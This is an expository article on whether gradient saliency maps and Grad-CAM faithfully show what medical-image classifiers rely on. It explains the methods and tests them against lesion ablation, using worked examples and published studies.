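# Faithfulness of gradient saliency maps and its testing by lesion ablation

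## Saliency maps, faithfulness and ablation

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that rates each location's supposed importance to one output of a neural network. Radiology researchers lay these maps over mammograms and chest X-rays to show which part of the image raised a network's score for cancer or pneumonia. Many common maps come from the network's derivatives, which a computer can calculate very quickly. The marked region may not have driven the score, so researchers test this by removing that region, or a lesion that a radiologist has outlined, then running the network again and measuring how much the score changes.

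### The classifier and its logit

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns one score per class. For a grey-scale mammogram of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the input is a list of a million numbers, written $x$ in the formulas below. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores match the labels on a large set of example images. The weights then stay fixed, so anyone with access to the classifier can alter a few pixels and attribute any change in the scores to the alteration.

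The logit, $z$, is the score the network gives a class before converting it to a probability. For a two-way question such as malignant or benign, the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a logit of 0 means a probability of one half. With many classes, the softmax function calculates each class's probability by dividing its $e^{z}$ by the sum of $e^{z}$ over all classes.

The choice between logit and probability affects every removal experiment, because equal changes in the logit $z$ do not produce equal changes in the probability $p$. If removing a region lowers $z$ from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982 and the region looks unimportant. The same drop of 2, from 1 to −1, lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives another reason to use the logit, which is that the probability of one class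 can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

### The plain gradient map

The same paper is the source of the simplest saliency map for deep image classifiers. The derivative of $z$ with respect to a pixel is the rate at which $z$ changes as that pixel brightens very slightly and every other pixel stays as it is. The plain gradient map is the size of that derivative at each pixel $i$:

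$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan and colleagues reached it by way of a linear classifier, $z = w^{T}x + b$, in which each pixel has one fixed weight and the size of the weight is a natural measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear. Close to one particular image $x_0$, though, a linear function approximates it:

$$z(x) \approx z(x_0) + w^{T}(x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

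Here $w$ is the list of derivatives at that image, and it serves as the weights. Back-propagation, which applies the chain rule from the output layer back to the input, computes all the derivatives in a single pass. For a colour image, the three authors kept the largest of each pixel's three values. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique, published in 2010 for a different kind of classifier.

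Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel whose brightening would raise the cancer score looks the same on the map as one whose brightening would lower it. The map also reflects only the effect of very small changes, ranking pixels by how little they would need to change to move the score. Simonyan and colleagues inferred that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object. They used a colour-segmentation program to turn the maps into object outlines and entered the 2013 ImageNet localization contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object positions. This is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, and it is evidence that gradient maps tend to land on objects. It does not show whether the score would have fallen without the highlighted pixels.

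Later methods use the derivative differently. Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a reference image to the input image. Grad-CAM uses derivatives to weight the network's internal feature maps, which gives a much coarser saliency map.

### Occlusion and ablation

A more direct way to find out what a region contributes is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier was identifying the object in a photograph or just using the surrounding context. They placed a grey square over one part of the image, ran the network, recorded the output, moved the square and repeated. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the sweep: the square moves by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom, and the changes at all its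 positions form the heat map. In terms of the logit, the value of an occlusion map at a region $r$ is

$$O(r) = z(x) - z(x_{\setminus r})$$

where $x_{\setminus r}$ is the image with region $r$ covered. Zeiler and Fergus themselves plotted the probability of the correct class. Many later studies use the logit, among them Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, who blurred a 12.5-millimetre window of a mammogram at a time, moved it in 6-millimetre steps and recorded the drop in $z$. The method is slow next to a gradient map. Sweeping a small square across a 224-by-224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes several hundred runs of the network, where the gradient takes one backward pass.

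In one of the 2013 examples, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the square sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In another, the strongest feature map in the network's top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the side of a car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, which shows that a strong response inside a network does not guarantee that the output depends on it.

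Covering a region is a form of ablation, which here means removing a region from the input image and running the unchanged network again. The network still needs a value for every pixel, so something must replace the region, such as grey, black, a blur, or tissue copied from nearby. This replacement, called the fill, can itself mislead. For example, a grey square adds a new shape with four sharp edges. The 2016 taxonomy describes a variant that covers the region with random pixel values to lower the risk that the patch adds a feature.

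Lesion ablation removes the image of a lesion from a scan, leaving the patient and the network unchanged. The word "ablation" has two other common meanings that can cause confusion. Doctors use it for the destruction of diseased tissue, for instance by heat. Machine-learning researchers use it for disabling or deleting parts of a network. Zeiler and Fergus use it this way in the paper that introduced the grey square, where their "ablation study" removes whole layers and retrains the network from scratch.

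### The map, the lesion and the output

In an invented example, a network gives a mammogram a malignancy logit of 2.1, and the saliency map is brightest on a mass that a radiologist has outlined and a biopsy has shown to be malignant. Filling in the mass with ordinary-looking breast tissue lowers the logit to 2.0, and so does filling in a patch of healthy tissue of the same size and shape. Covering a label printed in the corner of the film lowers it to −0.5. The logit therefore depends far more on the label than on the mass, although almost anyone looking at the map would conclude that the network had found the cancer.

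The heat map made it easy to confuse three questions: where the map points, where the lesion is, and what the output depends on. In this image, the map points to the lesion, but the output depends on something else. The table lists the terms for distinguishing these questions.

| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Agreement between the map and the annotated position of the lesion | Good: the map is brightest inside the outline |
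| Plausibility | The degree to which the map looks right to a human expert, whatever the network uses | Good: a radiologist would accept it |
| Faithfulness | The degree to which the map marks the regions that the output depends on, and no others | Poor: it marks the mass and leaves out the label |
| Reliance | How much the output changes when a given region is removed, compared with removing similar regions elsewhere | None on the mass: a drop of 0.1, the same as for healthy tissue |

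Reliance depends on the network and the image, so measuring it requires only the expert's outline of the lesion (the lesion mask) and a fill, not a saliency map. Faithfulness describes how well a map reflects what influences the network's output. For breast MRI, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) uses a definition under which an explanation should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A map can therefore fail by omitting a region that has substantial influence or by including one that does not.

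The opposite case to the invented mammogram is a map that highlights the corner label. A radiologist would reject the map, but it would correctly show what the network relies on. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a map, which highlights patient information in the background of an image and so exposes a flawed classifier. Terms vary in the literature. Lago and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity" and count overlap with a lesion outline as a measure of plausibility. It helps to keep overlap and plausibility separate, because an outline is a fixed annotation, while an expert judging whether a map looks right can also consider the surrounding anatomy.

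Much of this vocabulary comes from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures plausibility. They also ruled out judging explanations against human-provided correct answers, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Improved user performance is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagined a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights by design have nothing to do with how the model reached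 its output.

On Jacovi and Goldberg's account, a heat map can be treated as a claim and tested. Erasing the parts it ranks highest should change the decision, while erasing the parts it ranks lowest should leave it the same. The test assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. If either of two masses is enough to produce a high cancer score, removing only one may change nothing. They also think researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all. Their reason is that an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so a counter-example can always be found.

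In real networks too, saliency maps can become better localized without a consistent gain in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained two versions of a network to tell three kinds of brain tumour apart, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One version was trained in the ordinary way, and the other had an extra term in its training objective that rewarded Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. With the extra term, the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of total saliency inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Akter and colleagues then ran three tests that remove or restore parts of the image in order of saliency. The network trained with the extra term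 did better on one test (0.78 against 0.73) and worse on another (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better), and both networks scored 0.57 on the third.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one dataset and one random seed. The differences on the removal tests are also no larger than the spread between the five splits of the data, so a modest gain in faithfulness could have gone undetected. Still, anyone who had compared the maps only with the tumour outlines would have reported a clear improvement. Earlier work had shown that the type of tumour in these images can be predicted from parts of the slice outside the tumour. If a network uses those parts, a map concentrated tightly around the tumour could be a less faithful account of the network.

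### Maps as evidence in the clinic

The faithfulness of saliency maps matters because the way people interpret them can change a diagnosis. According to Jaheen, developers routinely show the maps with mammography classifiers, and people take a map that highlights the lesion as evidence that the malignancy score is based on the cancer. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast findings, three of the four radiologists valued the heat map as a quality check on the algorithm. The radiologists also reported that a plausible map, together with a stated certainty of 70–80%, led them to revise their first decision. The map on its own did not significantly raise their accuracy.

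Maps appear to raise clinicians' confidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that 24 of 33 explicit assessments reported more trust or confidence among clinicians who saw explanations. This is good only when the trust is warranted, and a plausible but unfaithful map would presumably have the same effect. However, in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, participants disagreed with the heat maps 45.8% of the time. Such disagreement is hard to act on, because it could mean that the map misrepresents the network, or that the map is accurate and the network is using the wrong part of the image.

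Researchers also confuse where a saliency map falls with what the network relies on. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* presents Grad-CAM maps that fall on abnormal cells as confirmation that the network learned relevant tissue structure rather than dataset artifacts. The maps' measured overlap with the experts' lesion masks was 0.08, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two regions of equal size with that score share about 15% of their area. Even a score near 1 would have shown only that the maps located the lesions, not that the network relied on them.

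Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration but write in their own name, propose a scorecard for people who approve or audit such systems. It rates plausibility and fidelity separately. They set no pass mark for either, leaving the threshold to be justified for each application.

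## What input gradients measure and where removal gives a different answer

The plain gradient map reflects only the effect of very small changes to the pixels. Ablation changes a whole region by a large amount, and the network's response can flatten out or reverse over such a large change. If the logit $z$ is a linear function of the pixels, its slope is the same everywhere and the gradient predicts the effect of removal exactly. Otherwise the gradient and ablation can give different results, even for a function of two inputs.

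### Saturation and redundancy

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each record one sign of disease, and that a network computes

$$z = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Both signs are present, so $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The inputs add up to 2, but $z$ is capped at 1, so a slight change to either input doesn't change $z$. Both gradients are 0, and a gradient map would be blank. Removing either input by setting it to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so $z$ is still 1. Removing both lowers $z$ to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal can both miss inputs that matter.

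The example combines two problems that can also occur separately. One is saturation, where small changes to an input no longer affect $z$ even though $z$ depends on that input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a case with a single input, equivalent to $z = \min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$. The gradient is 0, but setting $x$ to 0 lowers $z$ by 1, so here removal correctly shows a dependence that the gradient misses.

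Redundancy means that one input can stand in for another. Take $z = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. The gradient for $x_1$ is 1, as large as it can be for this function, yet removing $x_1$ lowers $z$ by only 0.1 because $x_2$ takes over. Removal in sequence does not settle the matter either. In the capped example, whichever input goes first seems worthless and whichever goes second seems to account for everything. (Patients with several lesions raise the same difficulty.)

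Saturation is easy to find in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks the output of Inception V4, a photograph classifier, as an image gradually fades in from a baseline image. The output for the correct class rises early, while the image is still faint, and then flattens. A plain gradient map uses the gradient at full strength, where the output barely changes.

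### Gradient times input

One simple repair is to multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel:

$$x_i \,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much a pixel contributes to $z$, whereas the gradient alone gives only a sensitivity. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the product is $w_i x_i$, which is exactly how far $z$ falls when $x_i$ goes to 0. For other networks, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order Taylor approximation of that fall, calculated as if the slope at the image stayed constant all the way to zero.

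A straight-line estimate can be very inaccurate. In the capped example the product is $1 \times 0 = 0$ for both inputs, so multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help. Shrikumar and colleagues also describe a case where gradient times input overestimates the effect of removal, using a unit that computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1, so removing $x$ lowers it by 0.1, but gradient times input is 10.1, about a hundred times too large. At $x = 9.9$ gradient times input is 0, so a change of 0.2 in the input changes the score by 10.1.

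Multiplying by the image also copies some of the image into the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a sharp black-and-white edge in a photograph can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. This makes the map look crisper and more convincing. They also note that if black has the value 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised it correctly.

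### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the derivative fluctuates with changes to the image that are too small to matter. They gradually added random noise to one image, so little that the first and last versions look identical, and the network classified every version correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel still varied greatly, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image.

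SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise $\epsilon_k$ of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|_{x+\epsilon_k}$$

With enough copies, SmoothGrad's map is the gradient of the average score across slightly noisy versions of the image. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well and that going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference. They also compared methods by eye on 200 randomly sampled images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which is evidence that its maps are plausible. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth and that the speckle might accurately show what the network does.

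SmoothGrad does little about saturation unless the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input out of the flat part of the function. In the capped example, independent noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ on each input pushes the sum below 1 in only about 2 of every 10,000 copies, so the smoothed gradient stays very close to 0.

Implementations differ. *When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook for students of medical imaging, takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. A derivative that flips between +1 and −1 then averages to 1 instead of 0, so this noise does not cancel.

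### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$. The baseline is meant to represent an absence of information, and for photographs they used black. As a number $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ changes steadily from one to the other. The score for pixel $i$ is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by its total change in value:

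$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the capped example with a baseline of zero, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path, so their sum is $2\alpha$. Each gradient is 1 until the cap takes effect at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0 after that. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 over the path, and each input scores 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, the same as the difference between $z$ at the image and $z$ at the baseline. This property is called completeness:

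$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = z(x) - z(x')$$

It follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each step along the path, the change in $z$ is the sum of the changes due to the individual pixels, and adding up all the steps gives the total change. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

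Completeness guarantees only that all the scores together sum to the fall in $z$ when the baseline replaces the entire image. The scores inside a region need not sum to the fall in $z$ when the baseline replaces only that region. The table compares the capped sum with two other functions. Here, "removing" an input means setting it to 0.

| Function | Inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ | Gradients | Fall in $z$ on removing $x_1$; $x_2$; both | Integrated Gradients from zero |
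|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ | (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0; 0; 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 0.9) | 1, 0 | 0.1; 0; 1 | 1, 0 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1; 1; 1 | 1, 0 |

The last function is from Sundararajan and colleagues. Removing either input takes $z$ to 0, but Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. A related method from economics, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. If the score is meant to predict what would happen if a region were removed, a score of 0 for $x_2$ is wrong.

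They justified Integrated Gradients with axioms because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate faults in the network, faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the image. They proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several later proofs that also single out Integrated Gradients, and notes that each fixes the family of methods and the path in advance. None of these proofs shows that the scores predict the effect of removing an input.

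The path also gives some reason to doubt the map. With Inception V4, the largest gradients occur at small values of $\alpha$, where the image is still very faint. Much of the final map can therefore come from the network's behaviour on images much darker than any it was trained on.

### How a black baseline hides dark evidence

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is 0 for any pixel that has the same value as the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always get an attribution of 0, even if they affect the network's output. For example, suppose the score is $z = 1 - x$, where $x$ is a single pixel that runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a darker pixel gives a higher score. If the pixel is black, Integrated Gradients gives it an attribution of 0 with a black baseline, 0.5 with a mid-grey baseline and 1 with a white baseline.

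This matters in radiology because some abnormalities appear dark on a scan, such as a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on a chest X-ray. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the effect on a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal are not highlighted. It also points out that a blood sugar reading of 0 would be fatal but, against a baseline of 0, would contribute nothing to a patient's predicted risk.

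The baseline also affects what a negative score means. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method, with a black baseline, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. They found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around their edges, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But if the lesions were darker than the surrounding retina, as haemorrhages are, the network may instead treat a dark interior as evidence of disease. Brightening those pixels from black would then lower the output, giving them negative scores.

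Even "a baseline of zero" is ambiguous. The chest X-rays in *When Explanations Lie* have pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so an image of zeros is mid-grey and black is −1. Someone who passes in zeros, as is usual, probably intends a black baseline but gets a grey one.

Other baselines also have faults. A baseline can give each pixel the permitted value furthest from its real one. Every pixel can then receive attribution, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the image, so it hardly represents the image's absence. A blurred copy favours fine detail because blurring barely changes pixels in smooth areas. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, and those pixels receive no attribution. Averaging over many random baselines reduces that problem but still requires choosing a distribution. Ablation involves a similar choice when removed pixels need replacement values.

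### Shattered gradients

Saturation and a badly chosen baseline cause important features to be missed. Gradient maps can also highlight pixels whose removal would change very little, partly because of how gradients behave in deep ReLU networks. A ReLU passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is linear and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps. A deep network is made up of an enormous number of linear pieces, and a small change to an image can cross many of them.

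Balduzzi and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed that in plain ReLU networks with random starting weights, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs roughly halves with each added layer. When they computed gradients along a line of closely spaced inputs, those of a 24-layer network looked like white noise. The correlation fell much more slowly in residual networks, whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers. The analysis covers only untrained networks, so it does not show how weakly correlated the gradients of a trained classifier are.

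Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, infer that the noise in saliency maps may be a property of the network rather than a fault of the method. A speckled map can then show exactly how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in the input, yet indicate almost nothing about how it would respond to the removal of a lesion.

Their own experiments suggest that smoothing does not always improve gradient maps. They ranked 11 methods on six measures, using ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets. With ResNet-50, a residual network, SmoothGrad had the best average rank on eye images, while the plain gradient was best on ultrasound and tied for best on CT. With ViT-Base, a transformer, SmoothGrad came last overall. The six measures include localization and stability as well as faithfulness, so we can't tell from these rankings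 which method best predicts the effect of removal.

### A function added to every logit

A softmax classifier with one logit per class leaves part of its gradients undetermined. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered what happens if the same function of the image, $g(x)$, is added to every logit:

$$\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

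The factor $e^{g}$ cancels, so every probability stays the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\partial g/\partial x$, which can be anything. Suppose $g$ is five times the brightness of one corner pixel. Every logit then has an extra gradient of 5 at that pixel, so a gradient map may well be brightest there, even though adding $g$ changes none of the network's predictions.

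An ablation test that measures one class's logit can have the same problem. If the corner pixel has brightness 1 and the test blacks it out, the extra term lowers every logit by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Measuring the difference between two logits or the logarithm of a probability avoids this, because $g$ cancels in both. A malignant-or-benign classifier with only one logit does not have this problem, because any change in the logit changes the probability.

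Nobody deliberately adds such a function when training an ordinary classifier, and the resulting gradient maps tend to show recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why, since training does not require it. They suggested that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. When they trained networks to make this model fit the data better, the gradients became more structured, and making the fit worse made them less structured. If they are right, a gradient map may look sensible because it reflects what is typical of a class rather than what determined the network's output for that image.

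### Feature leakage

Checking whether gradients point at the evidence requires images in which the location of the evidence is known. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made such a dataset, BlockMNIST, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block, chosen at random, contains a handwritten digit that determines the label, and the other contains a pattern that carries no information about the label.

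Networks with standard training learned the task almost perfectly, but their gradient maps highlighted both blocks. When the researchers put the digit in the top block of every image, the maps highlighted only that block. They called the effect feature leakage, because the map for one image highlights places where the evidence lies in other images. They also proved that it occurs in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on a simplified version of the task. Networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are tiny input changes designed to cause mistakes, showed much less feature leakage.

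The result makes sense because a derivative measures how the score responds to small changes in the input. A network that has to find digits in either block must be able to respond to digit-like strokes in both, so adding a faint stroke to the uninformative block could change the score. The gradient can therefore be large in that block even when nothing in it contributed to the prediction. Replacing the block with another uninformative pattern would directly test whether it contributed. Lesions also vary in location between patients, so it would not be surprising if gradient maps highlighted healthy tissue where other patients had tumours. BlockMNIST does not establish this for medical images, which are far less regular.

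### Suppressor variables

In the cases so far, the gradient and the effect of removal usually differ. With suppressor variables they agree, but people misinterpret the result. A suppressor carries no information about the label by itself, but it helps a model correct another feature that does. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. They suggest that lighting could play the same role in images.

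Their simplest example has a label $Y$, an unrelated nuisance $X_2$, and a measurement that mixes the two, $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best linear model is $z = x_1 + x_2$, which cancels the nuisance and recovers the label exactly. Its gradient is 1 for both inputs, although $X_2$ contains no information about $Y$. Suppose the label is +1 and the nuisance is 2.5. Then $x_1 = -1.5$ and $z = 1$, which is correct. Setting $x_2$ to 0 gives $z = -1.5$, which flips the prediction to the wrong class, so a removal test would rate the suppressor $X_2$ as very important.

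In Haufe and colleagues' other example, a suppressor can receive a weight larger in magnitude than that of the informative feature. The informative feature $X_1$ is the label plus noise, and the suppressor $X_2$ is only noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. In the best linear model, the weight on $X_2$ is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight on $X_1$. If the correlation is 0.8 and $s_1$ is twice as large as $s_2$, the weight on $X_2$ is $-1.6$ times the weight on $X_1$.

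Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one input) all assign importance to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues also criticize the standard removal tests, because a method that highlights suppressors will pass them. If faithfulness means marking what the output depends on, though, a map that highlights $x_2$ is faithful, because the model relies on it. But a doctor who sees part of an X-ray highlighted will usually assume that it contains signs of disease, and neither the map nor the removal test supports that. Telling a suppressor from real evidence requires knowledge of how the data arose, for instance whether the highlighted feature is associated with the disease at all.

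### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask what a user can learn from attribution scores alone. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the image and its average output over the baseline, which may be one image or a distribution. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have received from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of including a feature over many combinations of the other features.

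The user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. For example, does the output rise or fall as the feature increases? The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary across the interval of interest, and the baseline has some of its values outside that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

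Under these assumptions, any rule that decides from the attribution scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where both quantities refer to the worst case over the models that fit each description. Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin achieves equality, so the scores give no guaranteed advantage over guessing.

An example with a single feature shows how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A is $z = x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature gets a score of 1 in both. But a slight increase in $x$ from the input raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The score depends on the model's behaviour far from the input, where a flexible model can do almost anything. Bilodeau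 and colleagues show that any local behaviour can occur with any score. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models because it is +1 for A and −1 for B, and they prove that it always detects whether a model responds to a feature if the changes are small enough.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to the worst case. For the simple family $z = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of varying one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every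 case. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets. Each feature in the image datasets was a single pixel, so the experiment is weak evidence about regions the size of a lesion.

The theorem also doesn't establish how well these methods predict the effect of removal, because it covers only changes that stop short of the baseline value, and removal often sets a feature to exactly that value. In the example with models A and B, setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 in both, exactly as the scores predict. Completeness guarantees this match when there is only one feature, but not when there are two or more, as the table of small functions showed.

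Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. Suppose the slope of the model never exceeds $L$ and the user wants to detect a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$ when one feature moves by up to $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, they can guarantee no false alarms and a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

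For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a ten-pixel watermark would take an estimated 20,000 trials for a sensitivity above 90%. Replacing the watermark with one specified fill takes a single extra run of the network, but it tests only the effect of that fill.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to a single model, stable when the model is retrained and free of ties at the same time. In 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining with a different random seed changed which feature SHAP ranked first. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but correlated features then tie and the ranking no longer describes any one model.

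The impossibility result in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is bleaker than that of Bilodeau and colleagues in one respect, because it needs only very simple functions and a single group of correlated features. To get around this, the paper proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. Neighbouring pixels in a medical image are strongly correlated, and a lesion mask already defines a group of them.

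## How Grad-CAM can mark regions the network does not use

Grad-CAM scores patches of an image instead of single pixels. It uses derivatives from near the end of the network, so its maps are smooth, unlike speckled plain gradient maps. The maps also differ clearly between classes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) produced two maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog, one covering the cat and the other the dog. However, one step of the calculation can highlight regions that have no effect on the score or that lower it.

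### How Grad-CAM builds a map

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers, called activations, which record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because late layers respond to object parts rather than simple edges but still keep track of position. In VGG, a photograph classifier, each of these late feature maps is a grid of 14 by 14. The method has five steps:

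1. Run the network and store the activation $A^k_{ij}$ of every feature map $k$ at every position $(i,j)$.
2. Back-propagate from the logit $z$ to that layer to get the derivative of $z$ with respect to each activation.
3. Average the derivatives over all $N$ positions of a feature map, which gives one weight per map: $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the maps and replace negative totals with 0: $L_{ij} = \max\big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\big)$.
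5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring values.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values from the maps because those positions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too and were worse at locating the right one.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" tests faithfulness by comparing Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps, which show the effect of covering parts of an image. Across 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both maps ranked the locations in the same order. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient map, scored 0.168. Grad-CAM therefore matched the occlusion maps more closely, but its correlation with them was still weak.

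Grad-CAM had a more practical success with a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the training photographs turned out to show mostly male doctors and female nurses. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. The maps had apparently exposed a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't evidence for it.

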